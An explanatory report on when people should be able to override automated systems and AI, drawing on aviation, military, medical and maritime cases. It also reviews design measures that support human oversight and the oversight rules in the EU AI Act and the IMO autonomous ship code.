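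Something similar had happened over Japan in January 2001. A controller confused two Japan Airlines flights, and one crew followed his instruction to descend although TCAS was instructing them to climb. The other aircraft was also descending, as TCAS had instructed. The pilots saw each other in daylight and just avoided a collision, though the violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people. The Überlingen crews met at night, when they had much less chance of seeing each other in time.

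People can also act against correct information without deliberately rejecting it. In 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing. The crew, who were also fighting Iranian boats, reported a military aircraft descending. The Navy had trained them to trust human judgement over the system's, whereas the Army had taught the Patriot crews to trust their system.

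### A machine that waits until the pilot is out of time

The best argument for letting a machine overrule a person is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16s. It takes over when a working aircraft is heading for the ground because its pilot is unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page by the Air Force Research Laboratory.

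Wetsig explains in *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* that the system uses GPS and a digital map of the terrain. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. According to Air Force Reserve Command, as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity (5 g).

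A simplified calculation shows how little time is left. If an aircraft is diving at speed *v* and angle γ, and takes *t* seconds to roll upright, the height it needs is roughly:

height ≈ v sin γ × t + v² (1 − cos γ) / 4g

The first term is the height lost during the roll, and the second is the height lost while pulling up. The 4 is the 5 g pull minus the 1 g needed to counter gravity. At 250 metres a second in a 45-degree dive, with a one-second roll, the aircraft needs about 177 + 467 = 644 metres to recover. Without a recovery, it would hit the ground 3.6 seconds after reaching that height. A pilot who has not started to pull up by that height can no longer be relied on to do so.

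Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported that earlier systems gave warnings so often that pilots ignored them or switched them off. Auto GCAS acts only when almost any competent pilot would already have pulled up, so it seldom interrupts a manoeuvre that a pilot intends to complete. Pilots can still override it.

The official counts of lives saved differ slightly. AFRL credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, published by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. In *Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022), an Air Force Safety Center official puts the number of people saved at 15, which appears to include the pilots of three F-22s. The F-22 has a different version of the system, and Lockheed Martin considers only one of those three cases a definite save.

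All of these counts depend on judging what would have happened without the system. That is easy when the pilot was unconscious, but an alert pilot might have recovered without help. AFRL, which helped develop the system, also claims that it can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this kind, but that figure is a projection. Even so, saving a dozen or so lives is strong evidence for a system that takes control so rarely. According to Cremedas, pilots who once disliked the idea now ask when their aircraft will get it. Aviation Week reports in *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* that the US Navy will also begin installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers.

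### Do people and AI do better together?

Individual accidents can't show whether people usually improve on a machine's decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together.

On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which is usually considered small. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

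The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
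| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also judge well when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it reject good advice and accept bad advice. If so, an override is least useful where the machine most clearly outperforms its operator. Those are also the cases where designers are most tempted to justify the machine by pointing to the override.

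The type of task mattered too. Combinations fell short in tasks where people chose from fixed options, but not in those where they created something, such as a text or an image. However, only 34 results were for creative tasks, and the average gain could be due to chance.

An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis* covers 420 newer papers on generative AI and finds the same pattern. Human-AI pairs outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this is only a correlation. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the results, with limited checks by the researchers, so the figures may contain errors that a conventional review would have caught.

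These results are a good reason not to assume that adding a person improves a decision. But they are weak evidence about supervising a plant or an aircraft, for several reasons:

- In most of the experiments, the person and the AI each made a complete decision about the same case. A plant operator mostly watches a process that needs no decision, and has to notice when one is needed.
- The AI was often wrong, as the automation was in the laboratory studies of complacency. An AI that misjudges 27% of hotel reviews gives people constant practice at disagreeing with it, so the experiments may make them look like better supervisors than they are.
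- Participants usually saw little that the AI did not. An operator can hear a pump vibrating or telephone a colleague in another part of the plant, which the experiments leave out to the operator's disadvantage.
- The experiments measured average performance. An operator who slightly worsens a thousand routine decisions but prevents one explosion would look bad by that measure.
- Researchers identified the better party after seeing the results. A company choosing whether to remove its operators has to know beforehand that the machine is better, including in conditions it has not yet met.

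### Airbus and Boeing

Aircraft manufacturers have disagreed for decades about how far a pilot should be able to push an aircraft. Kahn and colleagues describe the limits on an Airbus as "hard" and those on a Boeing as "soft". In normal operation, a modern Airbus's computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, pulling more than 2.5 g or raising the nose far enough to stall. On a Boeing 777, the controls become heavier as the pilot approaches such limits, but the pilot can exceed them by applying enough force.

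Supporters of hard limits argue that a frightened pilot can pull back fully and get the most performance the aircraft can safely give, without having to judge where the limit is. But designers cannot foresee every emergency, which is the argument for soft limits: a pilot about to hit a mountain may choose to exceed the limit and risk damaging the wings to avoid a crash.

Both supporters and opponents of computer limits on pilots' control can cite accidents. In 2009, an Airbus A320 lost thrust in both engines after hitting geese and landed on the Hudson River in New York. All 155 people on board survived. US investigators found that the computer limits let the captain pull the stick fully back without the risk of stalling. In 2008, a faulty sensor unit on a Qantas A330 near Australia sent false readings, and the computers twice pitched the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening.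 The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond immediately, and 119 people were injured.

Supporters of pilot authority often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew recovered by pulling around 5 g, twice what the aircraft was designed for. A hard limit might have prevented that recovery, though it might also have kept the crew from losing control to begin with.

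On Air France 447, the computers switched off the stall protection when the airspeed readings failed, so the crash is a poor argument against hard limits. It does show a weakness in them, though, because pilots who are used to the protection can lose it in an emergency.

Accident rates can't settle the matter because crashes are too rare. Suppose one manufacturer's aircraft have one fatal accident per ten million flights and the other's have 20% fewer. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 3.5 billion flights by each fleet. At 20 million flights a year each, that would take around 175 years. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of the limits from differences in airlines, routes, training and the age of the aircraft.

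Accidents can reveal how a particular design fails, but not whether hard limits save more lives than systems pilots can override. The Qantas case shows that a hard limit can be dangerous when its data is wrong, and the 737 MAX crashes showed the same for software that pilots could override. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach is inherently better and that both work when manufacturers apply them consistently and explain them to pilots. That is a fair reading of the evidence, but the evidence is equally compatible with one approach being modestly safer.

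### The rescues that nobody counts

Accident files are a biased sample of human interventions. Suppose operators intervene 1,000 times, preventing 990 accidents and causing ten. The files will contain only the ten harmful interventions, so anyone who judged the operators from those files alone would wrongly conclude that they should never intervene.

When people stop an automated system's error from causing a disaster, the public sometimes learns of it only by chance. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signaled that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and ground radar had not confirmed it. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm, and the public did not learn of the incident until the 1990s. Few people would have heard of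 the Lion Air crew who switched off a 737 MAX's faulty trim if the same aircraft had not crashed the next day.

A few researchers have tried to count what people get right. Earlier research had found that pilots deal with a malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. From that figure, Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA roughly estimated in 2019 that pilots had managed about 157,000 malfunctions over ten years for each accident to which human error contributed. The ratio is useful because accident files focus on failures, but it greatly overstates how often pilots prevent crashes, since most malfunctions are minor and would not have caused a crash even if the crew had done nothing.

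Medicine has better data, because hospital computers record when a clinician dismisses a warning about a drug. In 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues reported that clinicians treating outpatients had overridden 53% of about 157,000 such warnings. Reviewers judged 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate. In a 2018 study of intensive care by Adrian Wong and colleagues, 82% of overrides were judged appropriate. Actual or potential harm from the drug followed 16.5% of the inappropriate overrides in that study, compared with 2.7% of the appropriate ones.

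These studies count both good and bad overrides, which accident reports can't do. They suggest that people can use the power to override well in one setting and barely better than chance in another. But dismissing a warning is much easier than taking over a failing machine, and the reviewers had time to consider each case, which the clinicians may not have had. No comparable count seems to exist for power stations, chemical plants or ships.

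Saves by a machine are easier to count than saves by a person. Auto GCAS leaves a record each time it pulls an aircraft up, so officials can add the case to its total. A pilot who notices the ground a second before the system would act and pulls up unaided leaves no such record. Comparing a machine's recorded saves with a person's recorded failures therefore favours the machine.

### When to limit the override

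The missing rescues weaken the general case for less override, but they don't rescue the decisions at Three Mile Island or Überlingen. A designer should restrict an operator's override when all three of these conditions hold:

1. **Speed.** The harm would arrive before the operator could check whether the machine is right.
2. **Reversibility.** Wrongly stopping the machine would do damage that is harder to undo than letting it act wrongly.
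3. **Information.** The machine knows more than the operator about the facts that matter, from sensors that do not all depend on one part.

TCAS meets all three conditions in most encounters, so the strict rule on following its instructions is about right. Auto GCAS meets them when a pilot is unconscious or disoriented. Pilots can keep the ability to override it, because a pilot alert enough to do so may know about something missing from the terrain map. Hard limits on an airliner meet the conditions only while the sensors work properly, so the computers must be able to detect bad data and return control to the pilots.

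The operators at Three Mile Island had time to investigate, so the decision did not need to be taken away from them permanently. Making them wait for specific readings before they cut the flow of emergency cooling water would have been justified, because they could have dealt with extra water later but could not have reversed a meltdown. A delay or a required check is often better than a ban because it guards against irreversible mistakes while leaving the decision with the operator. Petrov's decision should stay with a person under any version of the rule, since he had minutes to think, had reasons to doubt the satellites and could not have undone a nuclear strike.

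## What helps operators keep control?

An override is useful only if the operator has the information, understanding, time, skill and authority to use it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides the operator's job into monitoring (knowing what the system is doing and what could go wrong) and intervention (being able to stop or change it). Most of the experiments below concern monitoring. Support for measures that help people intervene comes more from accidents and engineering judgement than from experiments.

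### Planted test cases

An airport screener may work for years without seeing a real bomb, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener reports a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. Otherwise, staff search the bag.

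Planting images mainly helps maintain screeners' skill by giving them regular practice. It also lets the airport measure how well each screener is doing. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. It compared their scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly half again the odds of passing a covert test, enough to raise a screener's chance of passing from 79% to about 85%.

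A screener's score needs a lot of data to be meaningful. A rough comparison took about 100 planted images per screener, or about 3,400 bags at this airport's planting rate. For decisions that affect a screener's job, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a stricter standard that required 159 to 324 images. Scores also became less informative as the average rose above 90%, either because screeners had improved or because they had come to recognise the images, so airports have to keep replacing the easy ones.

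The airport study had no comparison group without planted images, so it doesn't show that planting makes people better at finding real threats. Laboratory experiments suggest that it can. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. The students found more of the Ts in the 250 ordinary displays when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the researchers had planted that kind.

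Other experiments found worse side effects. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting cases in simulated breast screening helped people find more targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. At that rate, screening 1,000 women would send about 200 healthy women for unnecessary tests. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce missed targets, including slowing people's responses and having them work in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms.

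The details of a planting scheme therefore matter:

- Planted cases must look real. Screeners judged about a third of the planted images at one airport unrealistic, in research by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*
- Feedback after every case can backfire. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite experiments in which it made people miss more rare targets, apparently because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find.
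- Screeners who only ever see planted threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted item. Airports still need covert tests with real objects.
- The scores cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out in a discussion of people who check AI-written research.

A hospital could use the same method by mixing in old cases with a wrong AI answer and identifying them to staff before they affect anyone's treatment. A power station can't safely show false readings to the people running a live reactor, so it should plant faults in a simulator instead.

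### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

An operator who sees the machine's answer first may look only for reasons to accept it. Asking operators for their own answer first helps them understand the case and maintain their skills, because they have to work through it themselves.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs: they answered first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

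| Result for choosing the ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced the harm from wrong advice without reducing the overall benefit of the AI. But when the AI was wrong, participants who used these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better than a simple delay. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. Participants who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a satisfaction survey is a poor way to choose between designs.

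Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice in a study of 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists with an AI that read X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer, but when they disagreed with the AI they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion, which suggests that giving a first answer can also make people stubborn.

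Giving a first answer before seeing the AI's answer also does not guarantee that a person will look at the evidence again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied radiology residents who read mammograms alone and then saw an AI's output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

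The best evidence from a working setting for having people decide before they see the AI's results is the ScreenTrustCAD breast-screening study. Its radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's results, though this gave up most of the work the AI could have saved. There is time to decide first when reading a mammogram or reviewing a planned military strike, but not when a pilot has five seconds to follow a collision warning.

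### Showing the machine's confidence

A confidence display shows the operator how likely the machine's answer is to be right in the case at hand. It helps meet the condition of understanding only if the numbers are accurate, so answers marked 90% should be right nine times out of ten.

In a study John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter published in 2006, thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches while a neural network advised them how to handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the network's overall reliability, while the others also saw its confidence as it changed. Those who saw its confidence stalled less often and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. In the meal experiment, by contrast, adding a message such as "The AI is 60% confident" when the AI was uncertain worked no better than an explanation alone. One difference is that the pilots could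 see the aircraft respond and try something else, whereas the participants choosing ingredients got one attempt.

Confidence displays also direct attention away from some errors. Suppose a machine gives 10,000 answers. It is confident in 9,000, of which 1% are wrong, and unsure about 1,000, of which 20% are wrong. An operator who checks only the unsure answers can catch 200 of the 290 errors by checking a tenth of the answers. The other 90 errors are marked as confident, which discourages operators from checking them. Learned systems are often confidently wrong about inputs unlike their training data, so those 90 may include the strangest and most dangerous cases.

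### Explanations

Explanations meant to help operators judge whether an AI's answer is right often just make the answer more persuasive. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In the hospital trial by Jabbour and colleagues, images that explained the AI's reasoning did not protect clinicians from its bias.

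In five studies with 731 participants, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations reduced people's reliance on the AI's wrong answers only when checking the explanation took less effort than solving the problem. A route drawn through a maze is easy to check because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. A list of the factors that influenced an AI's diagnosis is usually less helpful, because the doctor has to make the diagnosis again to know whether those factors were the right ones.

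Designers should therefore ask whether an explanation gives the operator something to check, as CORA's cited sources did for the dermatology physicians. Breaking an answer into steps can also help. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people verified and corrected a data analysis better when the AI split it into goals and assumptions they could edit. Checking and editing take time, so explanations suit a clinic better than a cockpit in an emergency.

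### Returning the task to the operator

If people stop monitoring a machine that does a task for them, one remedy is to have them do the task themselves for a while. This gives them information about the current state of the process and keeps their skills in practice. Regular hand-flying by airline pilots is an example.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested the idea in 1996 with a flight simulation much like the one in the earlier complacency experiments. An automatic routine monitored the engine gauges during three half-hour sessions. The volunteers were all poor at noticing its failures for the first 40 minutes. Some then monitored the gauges themselves for ten minutes before the routine took over again. Afterwards they noticed significantly more of its failures than the volunteers who had not. It made no clear difference whether everyone got the task back at a fixed time or only those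 who were monitoring badly did.

The evidence comes from volunteers in a laboratory over an hour and a half, so it does not show how often a plant operator would need the task back over a career. Every handover also carries a risk. On the *John S. McCain*, the crew lost track of who was steering when they split the controls between two stations. A scheduled return of the task to the operator should therefore happen in calm conditions, with a clear signal of who has control, and never just because the machine is performing poorly.

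Some designers want the machine to decide when to return a task, based on the operator's workload or alertness. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 12 articles, recommends such designs, as well as ones in which person and machine share decisions. The review did not test any of them. A machine that misjudges the operator's workload could hand over a task at a bad moment, so a fixed schedule seems the safer place to start.

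### Displays that show what the automation will do next

An operator can step in earlier if the display shows the machine's current goal, what it will do next and how close it is to its limits. For example, an automatic valve controller might show that it has opened the valve to 95% to compensate for a leak. This helps give the operator the information and time needed to keep control.

In a 2016 study by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, people supervised several unmanned vehicles with help from a software agent, which recommended one plan for each mission and offered an alternative. The recommendation was wrong in three missions out of eight because the agent lacked information that the operator had. People chose better when the display also showed the agent's reasoning and its uncertainty about the outcome, and their workload and response times did not increase. However, people might pay less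 attention to this extra information if the agent were wrong less often.

Professionals often overlook information that is in plain view. In a 2007 simulator study, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who often failed to check the panel showing the autopilot's mode and missed some changes. Goedicke and colleagues propose physical controls that move with the automation. A switch would flip when the machine changes a setting, a button would resist being pressed when the action is dangerous, and a cover over the emergency stop would open when conditions become unstable. The throttle levers on some Boeing aircraft already move when the computer changes engine power. The newer designs are early prototypes that nobody has tested with operators.

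Saghafian and colleagues point out that a good display is only part of oversight, because the operator must also be able to act on what it shows.

### Fewer and better alarms

Redesigning alarms helps give operators the information and time they need. Engineers review each alarm to determine what the operator should do about it. If no action is needed, they remove the alarm or turn it into a log entry. They suppress alarms that follow from another one, such as a low-flow alarm after someone has stopped a pump, and rank the rest by urgency. EEMUA 191, the industry guideline, suggests giving the highest priority to only about 5% of alarms.

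In 2014, Deborah Whalen and colleagues described a trial on a heart unit at Boston Medical Center. Staff changed the default heart-rate limits, removed audible alarms that stopped by themselves, and upgraded some others so that a nurse had to respond each time. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week (one every seven seconds) to 10,000 (one a minute).

This is good evidence that a working unit can remove most of its alarms without new equipment, but weaker evidence about safety, because the study compares one unit before and after the change, and deaths from missed alarms are too rare for such a study to measure. The work mainly takes engineers' and clinicians' time. They might also remove an alarm that someone will one day need, so they should write down the reason for each removal.

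### Limits on how many systems one person supervises

A limit on the number of machines per operator serves the condition of time. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple way to estimate it in 2003:

number of machines ≈ NT / IT + 1

One operator can in principle supervise *NT*/*IT* + 1 machines, where *NT* is how long a machine can safely run without attention and *IT* is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If a ship can sail alone for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention, the limit is 20/4 + 1 = 6 ships. That leaves the operator no time to work out what has been happening on each ship. If this takes another four minutes per ship, the limit falls to 20/8 + 1 = 3.5, or three ships in practice.

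In a 2008 study, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added such delays to a simulation of one person controlling several drones, and the number that person could manage fell by up to 67%. Loss of awareness was the largest source of delay. A company that sets its ratio from the simple formula is therefore likely to set it too high.

Evidence from airport screening suggests that the pace of work may matter more than the length of a shift. European rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes. A four-month field study in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) tested screeners who worked for up to an hour in a separate room. They became worse at finding planted threats over time only when they had many images to inspect per minute. A control centre should similarly reduce the number of ships per person when traffic or weather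 gets worse. This requires having spare operators on duty, and their wages are the main cost.

### Independent information for the person who approves

An operator who sees only the machine's output has little basis for rejecting it. Independent information helps meet the conditions of information and understanding, and its source can be as simple as a second sensor, the original image, or a phone line to someone at the scene.

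After Three Mile Island, US regulators required plants to show the actual position of relief valves, not just the signal sent to them, and to install an instrument that shows how close the coolant is to boiling. These changes addressed two false beliefs that had led the operators to cut the emergency cooling. The accident is enough reason to make such changes, even though nobody has tested them in a randomised trial in a power station.

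Independent sources of information require extra equipment and time to compare them. The sources will sometimes disagree when nothing is wrong, so operators need a rule for handling disagreements. A second source that nobody has to consult is easy to ignore, as the Loran-C receiver was on the *Royal Majesty*. A better procedure requires operators to record the independent reading before approving an action.

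### Drills without the automation

Many emergency plans assume that staff will "switch to manual", but a company can't know whether they are able to until they try. A drill serves the conditions of skill and authority, because it gives people practice and reveals whether anyone is willing to give the order. A useful drill has four parts:

1. Managers decide beforehand what would justify turning off the automation, such as corrupted sensor data or a suspected cyberattack.
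2. They name the person on each shift who may do so without asking for permission.
3. They set a target, such as stable manual operation within 30 minutes.
4. Staff then run the unit without the automation while observers record how long each step takes and which information people miss.

The automatic protection system must stay on throughout. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test for which operators had disabled several protections. Sites should start in a simulator and move to real equipment only where a mistake would disrupt production without killing anyone.

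In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff restored power within hours by travelling to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The distributors still had equipment that worked by hand and people who knew how to use it. The case supports keeping a manual fallback, but it doesn't show how often staff must rehearse or how much drills improve their performance. Drills reduce output and take staff time, which makes them easy to postpone.

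### The Norwegian method for checking a design

Most of these measures are cheaper to include before a control room is built. Since 2003, Norway's oil and gas industry has used a review method called CRIOP, in which operators, designers and managers work together to check control rooms during design and operation.

In the first, the group compares the design with a checklist of good practice for screens, alarms, staffing, procedures and the like. In the second, it works through scenarios, such as a gas leak during a communications failure. The group draws a timeline with a row for each person and system. At each event, it asks whether the operator would notice, understand, decide and act in time. If a remote operator has two minutes to close a valve but needs three to find out which installation is leaking, the group has found a flaw that designers can still fix before the system is built.

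*MAS*, a project proposal from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, explains why the method needs updating for automation and remote operation. Some users said they did not always understand what their systems were doing. The timelines suit well-defined scenarios but can miss problems caused by many systems depending on one another. SINTEF therefore planned to try adding STPA, a technique that looks for unsafe commands even when no part has failed. For example, a shore centre might take control of a ship correctly but a minute too late.

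CRIOP can cover all five conditions, and its main drawback is that it takes several days of skilled people's time. Its long use shows that companies find it practical, but not that it prevents accidents. The review finds only the problems that the group thinks of, so the group should include people who have worked with similar automation and seen it fail.

The table gives the main conditions each measure serves and how well the evidence supports it.

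| Measure | Conditions served | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planted test cases | Skill | Good in airports as a way to measure skill; laboratory only for improving detection, with mixed results |
| Deciding first | Understanding, skill | Mixed in experiments; one supportive study in working breast screening |
| Confidence displays | Understanding | Mixed; one good simulator study with pilots |
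| Explanations | Understanding | Weak overall; better in experiments when the explanation is easy to check |
| Returning the task at intervals | Information, skill | Promising, but from the laboratory only |
| Displays of present and next actions | Information, time | Promising in simulations; moving controls are untested |
| Fewer, ranked alarms | Information, time | Good in a working hospital unit for reducing alarms; weak for preventing harm |
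| Supervision limits | Time | Moderate, mainly from simulations; a field study of screeners supports limiting the pace of work |
| Independent information | Information, understanding | Strong support from accidents; little from trials |
| Drills without automation | Skill, authority | Recommended on the basis of real incidents, without a controlled test |
| CRIOP design review | All five | Long industrial use, without a controlled test |

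## Do rules that require human oversight secure control?

Drills, spare operators and design reviews cost money, so some companies will adopt them only if the law requires it. Two recent sets of rules, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act and an international code for autonomous ships, require human oversight. They describe in some detail what an overseer should be able to do, but neither requires anyone to measure whether the overseer can do it.

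### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, the company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
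2. remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
3. interpret the system's output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says exactly who this person is or how to do the job. Some flexibility is unavoidable, because a radiologist and a grid controller need different skills.

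The lack of any rule on time is more serious. A hospital could give a radiologist the training and authority to reject an AI's reading of a mammogram, but assign her so many mammograms that she only has time to agree. A regulator could argue that such oversight is not "effective", but neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum workload to support the argument.

Knowing about automation bias is also a weak safeguard. When Skitka taught students about the bias, they followed fewer wrong instructions from an automated aid but missed just as many of the events it failed to announce. A radiologist who knows about the bias might therefore question the software's mark on a healthy breast and still overlook a cancer it left unmarked.

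Article 14 has one requirement that an inspector can check by counting people. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. Even this requirement sets no standard for how accurate the people confirming a match must be.

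### Which industries it reaches, and when

Article 14 applies directly to some of the industries that depend on human override, but not to others.

| Industry | Does Article 14 apply directly? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Yes, to AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment, and to AI that triages emergency patients | August 2028 for devices, December 2027 for triage |
| Electricity, gas, heating and water supply | Yes, to AI that serves as a safety component in running the supply | December 2027 |
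| Chemical plants | In part, through product laws such as those on pressure equipment | August 2028 |
| Civil aviation, rail and marine equipment | No. The EU must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under each sector's own laws | Depends on the sector |
| Weapons | No. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes | Never |

Aviation's rules include the proposals EASA has built around its levels of AI. For weapons, the nearest American equivalent is Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement and also gives no figure.

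The Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules people wrote. It would therefore not cover MCAS, the collision warning system TCAS or a conventional protection relay in any industry. Most of the accidents that show how human control fails involved such automation.

The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for listed uses, such as electricity supply, and in August 2027 for products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission had proposed the delay largely because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) puts the delay first among eight changes that companies should prioritise.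 The package also amends the EU's aviation and machinery regulations.

The delay matters for longer than 12 or 16 months, because systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their developers change the design significantly. A hospital that buys software in early 2028 may therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying.

### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) took effect for cargo ships on 1 July. It is voluntary, so it sets out what companies and governments "should" do.

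One human master is responsible for the ship at any given time, however automated it is. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. An owner who keeps even a small crew therefore can't move the master ashore. Read literally, this provision also means that the master should be on board if an uncrewed ship rescues people from the water, even though the master might be hundreds of miles away.

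Crew and remote operators who manage the ship should be able to understand the system's output, check its decisions where appropriate, and intervene or override it. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they take control. An autonomous navigation system should have a simple override that works independently of it and gives control immediately.

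Several provisions address problems that have caused accidents elsewhere:

- Only one place should be able to control the ship at a time, and both the ship and the centre should clearly show which one it is. The crew of the *John S. McCain* lost track of exactly this.
- Where practicable, one situation should set off no more than one alert. The operators at Milford Haven received far more than they could read.
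- If the ship can no longer operate within its planned limits, it should enter a fallback state that designers have defined and assessed in advance.
- Remote operators should take part in testing the system in realistic scenarios before it receives its certificates.

The code does not limit how many ships one person may supervise. A centre that runs several ships needs a watchkeeping plan approved by each country where the ships are registered, and those countries may need to review their approval if the centre takes on another ship. This approach is better than a fixed ratio if the countries review plans well, since the safe number depends on traffic and weather. However, the code leaves them to find their own evidence of what number is safe.

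### Can a ship be autonomous if someone must always be ready to take over?

The main legal criticism of the code is that its definition of autonomy seems to contradict its requirements for human oversight and minimum manning. The code defines equipment as autonomous if designers have built and verified it to determine what to do, under specified conditions, without human intervention. Friedman (2026), who made this criticism of a late draft in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, doubts that any function could be completely autonomous in practice under these requirements. She also finds it unclear whether a remote operations centre could run without people.

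The adopted text partly answers this. It defines a remote operator as a qualified person and allows remote operators to fill some or all of the required posts, so a ship can meet minimum manning requirements without a crew on board. The definition of autonomy is also compatible with keeping a human on the loop.

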